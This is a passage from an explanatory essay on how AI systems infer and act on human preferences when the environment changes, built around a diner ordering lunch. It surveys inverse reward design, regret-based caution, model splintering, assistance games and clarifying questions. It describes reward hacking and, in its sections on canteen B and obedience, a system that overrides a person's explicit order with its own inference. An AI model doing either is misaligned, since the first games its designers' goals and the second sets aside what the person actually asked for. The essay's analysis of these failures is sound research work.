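They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. This still requires a normative assumption, but the people affected would supply it. They may find it easier to agree on how a good assistant orders lunch than on what the diner ultimately wants, though there is little evidence either way so far. Edelman and colleagues want to build *thick models of value* that include reasons and social meaning. They hope these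 models will guide decisions in new situations, but describe the work as still mostly theoretical.

### What would be the right order in canteen B?

These views can conflict over a single lunch. Suppose the diner learned in canteen A to take green dishes for her health. In canteen B, the system tells her that the green dish is usually the less healthy one there. She thinks about it and says she still wants it, because she has grown fond of green food.

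| What makes an order valid in canteen B | What the system should order |
|---|---|
| It serves the goal that her rule served in A | The healthier dish |
| It satisfies evolved likings, corrected for modern conditions | Unclear |
| She would choose it when informed and unhurried | The green dish |
| She never chooses the other dish when this one is available, leaving out suspect choices | The green dish, if her informed choices are consistent |
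| It fits the reasons she accepts for weighing health against pleasure in B | Probably the green dish, unless her reasons point elsewhere |

The first row is the most troubling because a system that relied only on the history of her rule would overrule a clear and informed request in favor of its own inference about what the rule was for. Resource rationality seems safer for suggesting what she might want than for deciding it.

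Her answer deserves more weight, but she may not have had that preference before the system asked. If the system had told her that the green dish contains twice the cream, she might have chosen the other dish and felt just as sure. If her preference was fixed all along, at least one of those answers would be a mistake. If she forms a preference only when asked, both could be genuine, and the system's wording would have helped decide what she wants.

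## How should a system act when the new environment differs from the old one?

The system has to order lunch in canteen B without knowing for certain whether the diner wants health or greenness. Suppose it considers the two readings equally likely, can read the nutrition labels, and has 100 lunches to order, each from a pair of dishes. In 20 pairs the green dish is also the healthier one, so it suits both readings. In the other 80, the healthier dish isn't the green one, so either choice suits only one reading.

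### Averaging, worst-case choice and asking

*Averaging* means choosing the option with the highest expected value across the readings. In a conflicting pair each dish is worth half a point on average, so the system can expect 20 + 40 = 60 points whatever it orders. At odds of 51 to 49 in favour of health, it would order the healthier dish all 80 times, just as it would at 99 to 1. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that averaging amounts to acting on a single reward, the average of the candidates, so it ignores how much they disagree.

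*Worst-case choice* means scoring each plan under the reading that suits it least, then picking the plan with the highest score. Over the 100 lunches, the system would order the healthier dish in 40 of the conflicting pairs and the green dish in the other 40, which scores 60 points under either reading. Its regret is 40 points, half the largest possible regret of 80.

Suppose the canteen also sells a plain sandwich, worth 0.4 points under either reading. Because either dish might be worth nothing to her, a system that considers the worst case separately for each lunch buys the sandwich in all 80 conflicting cases and ends up with only 52 points.

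The system could also ask her. Suppose the annoyance of being asked subtracts two points. If her answer settles all 80 conflicts, the system earns 98 points. With only four conflicting lunches to come, the question would gain two points and lose two, so it would not be worth asking.

| Strategy in canteen B | Points if she wants health | Points if she wants greenness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with ties going to the healthier dish | 100 | 20 |
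| Worst-case choice over all 100 lunches | 60 | 60 |
| Worst-case choice for each lunch | 52 | 52 |
| One question, answered correctly | 98 | 98 |
| One question, answered "green" out of habit | 18 | 98 |

Asking looks like by far the best strategy until the last row, where she says "green" regardless of what she wants and the system believes her. All the strategies also assume that one of the two readings is true.

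### Treating a reward as evidence about one environment

The equal odds in this example are made up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* as a way to work out such odds. It treats a reward function as evidence about what people want in the environment it was designed for, but as little evidence about what they want elsewhere.

In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that covers dirt, grass and the target. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The method then works as follows:

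1. Work out how the robot would behave with the written reward in the environment she had in mind.
2. Score that behaviour by each candidate for the true reward. The higher the score, the more likely it is that a designer with that true reward would have been satisfied with what she wrote.
3. Combine these likelihoods with the initial odds to get a probability for each candidate.
4. In the new environment, draw a sample of candidates and choose the route whose worst score across the sample is highest.

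Step 2 uses a version of the Boltzmann formula:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the old environment)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The old environment had no lava, so a candidate reward that penalises lava heavily gives the robot's behaviour there the same score as one that ignores lava. Both candidates remain equally likely, so the cautious robot goes around the lava.

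We can treat an inferred reward in the same way. In canteen A, a system that maximises greenness gets the healthier dish 90% of the time, so a designer serving a diner who wants health might well be satisfied with it. Suppose β is 5, the value is the share of lunches that suit the diner, and the designer can pick only health or greenness as the reward. The designer would then pick greenness 62% of the time if the diner wants greenness and 38% of the time if she wants health. If both goals were equally likely at the start, a designer's choice of greenness leaves a 38% chance that she wants health, whereas the Boltzmann calculation for canteen A left almost no chance. This result depends heavily on β, and at β = 50 the chance falls below 1%.

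Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in 2017 on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest versions, where the robot's sensors could tell lava from other ground, the method reliably kept the robot out of the lava. In one of these versions, two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps, but on the test maps one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target.

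The method also helped when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers for each square. The method did much worse when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot could then mistake lava for the target.

Later researchers tried to find failures before the robot encounters them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) used the system to search for simulated environments that would reveal most about the true reward, much as Villin and colleagues chose which environments to watch. The designer then revised the reward for those environments. In a simplified task where a car changes lanes, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen traffic faster than other ways of choosing environments. He and Dragan warn that if the real world is drastically different from the simulations, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

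*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. If creamy pesto is rare on the training menus, a system that pursues greenness does almost as well on average as one that pursues health. Training on the menus where the system's regret is greatest would make the pesto appear much more often. But calculating that regret requires knowing the true goal, which nobody knows in the canteen example.

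### Where caution breaks down

Worst-case choice protects the diner only against the possibilities on the system's list. Suppose she is allergic to walnuts, and neither reading accounts for allergies. If a green salad with walnuts is the healthier dish, it is the best choice under both readings, and even the most cautious system orders it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. The list can, however, include rewards that the designer couldn't have written, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018).

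Their model of the designer's mistakes also fits heuristics poorly. It implicitly treats mistakes as independent, but a person who chooses by colour makes the same mistake repeatedly. They left such systematic errors to future work.

A longer list creates the opposite problem. With enough candidates, every dish is terrible under at least one of them, so a system that plans for the worst case may order nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves a related result about a system that can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting can earn up to one point or lose any amount. If every situation is far from the system's past experience, the system has no safe way to discover where acting would help.

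Worst-case choice can also depend on an arbitrary decision about where to put zero. If we score one conflicting pair relative to the green dish, the green dish gets 0 under both readings. The healthier dish gets +1 if she wants health and −1 if she wants greenness, so its worst case is −1 and the system orders the green dish. If we score the pair relative to the healthier dish instead, the same reasoning makes the system order the healthier dish.

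Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results from the average features of the training environment, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. They expect the best reference point to vary from case to case.

Regret avoids this problem because it compares each dish with the best one available under the same reading. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data. For planning in a new environment, that loss is the regret. They note that most existing methods instead pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and act as if it were true, without estimating the loss that might result.

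The size of the remaining loss shows whether the system needs more information about what the designer wants. In canteen B, the best cautious plan still risks losing 40 points. If she can accept a loss of only 10, better planning won't help, and the system needs to learn more about her goals.

### Noticing that a concept no longer fits

A system can be cautious or ask at the right moment only if it detects that something has changed. It can do this by measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this approach to language models that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest reward. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar examples. When the small network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unfamiliar and gets a lower score. This reduced *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score without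 doing what the designer wanted.

Unfamiliarity isn't quite the right thing to measure in the canteen. New plates would look unfamiliar but wouldn't matter, while a bowl of green pasta might look ordinary even though its colour no longer indicates that it is healthy.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal values, describes a more specific warning sign that he calls *model splintering*. It can happen when a system replaces a coarse description of the world with a finer one. The system must then restate its old reward in terms of the new features so that the two agree in every old situation. If several natural restatements do this but disagree about new situations, the reward has splintered.

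For example, suppose that in canteen A every healthy dish was low in salt, low in fat and high in fibre. "Order healthy food" could then mean any of the three. In canteen B, the soup is salty but low in fat, and the nut roast is fatty but high in fibre. The system can work out which dish on the new menu best fits each meaning. If the same dish is best for all three, the system can order it. If not, it has a good reason to ask or to be careful.

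Armstrong adds that the system should compare its new description directly with the original environment. Suppose it recorded only colour in canteen A, concluded that the diner wanted green dishes, and took that goal to canteen B. When it later learns to read nutrition labels, "green" still has a clear meaning, so the system sees no problem with its goal. It notices the ambiguity only if it goes back to canteen A's menus and finds that health could also explain her choices.

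This test works only if the system has the relevant features, and it depends on what counts as "natural". "Order green dishes" and "order green dishes except this pesto" agree about everything in canteen A, so without some restriction, a single new dish would split every goal into conflicting versions. Armstrong excludes such contrived versions by requiring simplicity, but leaves room for judgement about how simple a version must be.

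Even after a reliable warning, the system still has to decide what to do. If the diner has a clear view about salt that she never had to express, asking her will help. If she has never considered whether salt matters more than fat, the system has to help her extend her idea of health or settle the question another way. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes this task of extending a concept to new situations and argues that it requires continued training on new data while the system is in use.

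### Learning what someone wants while helping

In an *assistance game*, a person and a system act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system therefore has a reason to learn from what she does while it works. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the system also has less reason to deceive her, because its reward depends on her actual goal, whereas a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can do well by flattering people.

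Earlier researchers had solved such games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a game about placing blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, earning a point for each correct block and losing one for each mistake. It predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, then searches for helpful actions. If the person knocks down a block because a wall is too high, the assistant learns the right height and removes the other blocks above it.

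With a simulated builder, the assistant did about 26% of the building and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real people rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

The results depended on a good model of the builder. A simulated builder that approximated Boltzmann rationality finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and it predicted their actions badly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. The houses in the tests were new to the assistant, but the rules of the game were the same, and the researchers told each participant what to build. The study is therefore good evidence that a system can learn an unfamiliar goal in a familiar environment, but it doesn't test what happens when the person's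 usual methods stop working.

Some assistance games consist mainly of conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the system asks a question only if the estimated improvement in its action outweighs the burden of asking. In a kitchen where green dishes are always the healthier ones, a system using this method wouldn't ask the diner whether she cares about color or health, because her answer couldn't change which dish it orders.

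They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct an answer afterwards. The diner could also send a dish back, but only if she noticed the problem, and she can't see how much cream is in the pesto.

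Asking people questions often leaves much of what they want unclear. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant and questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products. They ranked the right product first 48% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The rate varied from 18% for travel mugs to 67% for antacids and dog treats. The shopper was a language model with a specific target product, so indecision can't explain the failures.

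### When her answer comes from the old rule

Unlike the diner, the simulated users in both studies also had no habits from another environment. When asked which dish she would like in canteen B, the diner may say "the green one" because that was a good answer in canteen A.

Suppose the system assumes she names the dish she wants 90% of the time. If it asks about a conflicting pair and she says "green", its estimate of the probability that she wants greenness rises from 50% to 90%. If it asks about another pair and gets the same answer, the estimate rises to 99%. But if she answers from habit, she would have said "green" both times whatever she wanted, so the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

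A system that allows for this learns more slowly. If it assigns a 50% chance that she always answers from habit, her first answer raises the probability only to 63%, and her second to 64%. It can then infer that repeating the question is nearly useless, and try telling her what is in the dishes before asking again. The previous section discusses the problem of how much authority her considered reply should have.

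The same difficulty affects guarantees that rely on a human mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that a system can earn high rewards while avoiding catastrophes if it can ask a mentor for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that this requires a capable mentor. A diner who knows canteen A well may be a poor mentor in canteen B, even though she knows best what she likes.

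*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the system can't interpret an action in isolation, because what it should infer depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. An assistance game therefore still needs an accurate planner. Staying uncertain about her reward function doesn't help much if the system is confident in a wrong model of how she chooses.

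### When should the system just do as it is told?

If the diner asks for the green dish, the system could simply bring it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a system that infers her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on them. If its model is right and she isn't perfectly rational, the system that infers does better on average, because it can correct her mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can improve on her orders in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences.

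This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she orders chips whenever the salad contains walnuts. A system with no record of walnuts may infer that she prefers chips. If she then asks for a salad without nuts, it may bring her chips, while an obedient system would bring the salad.

In simulations with ten options at each step, Milli and colleagues found that a system missing some of the relevant features could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. A system with these extra features still did better than an obedient one, and it followed orders more often than it would have with only the relevant features. If a designer isn't sure whether a feature such as walnuts matters, it is therefore safer to include it.

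They also suggest a trial period in which the system obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. The action chosen by their inference method should nearly always match a person's first order, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something. In that case, the system keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't.

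A trial period would not catch the mistake in the canteen, however. A system that infers the diner wants green food would correctly predict every order she makes out of habit, so it would pass the trial. The trial would reveal more if someone told her, before she ordered, which dish was healthier.
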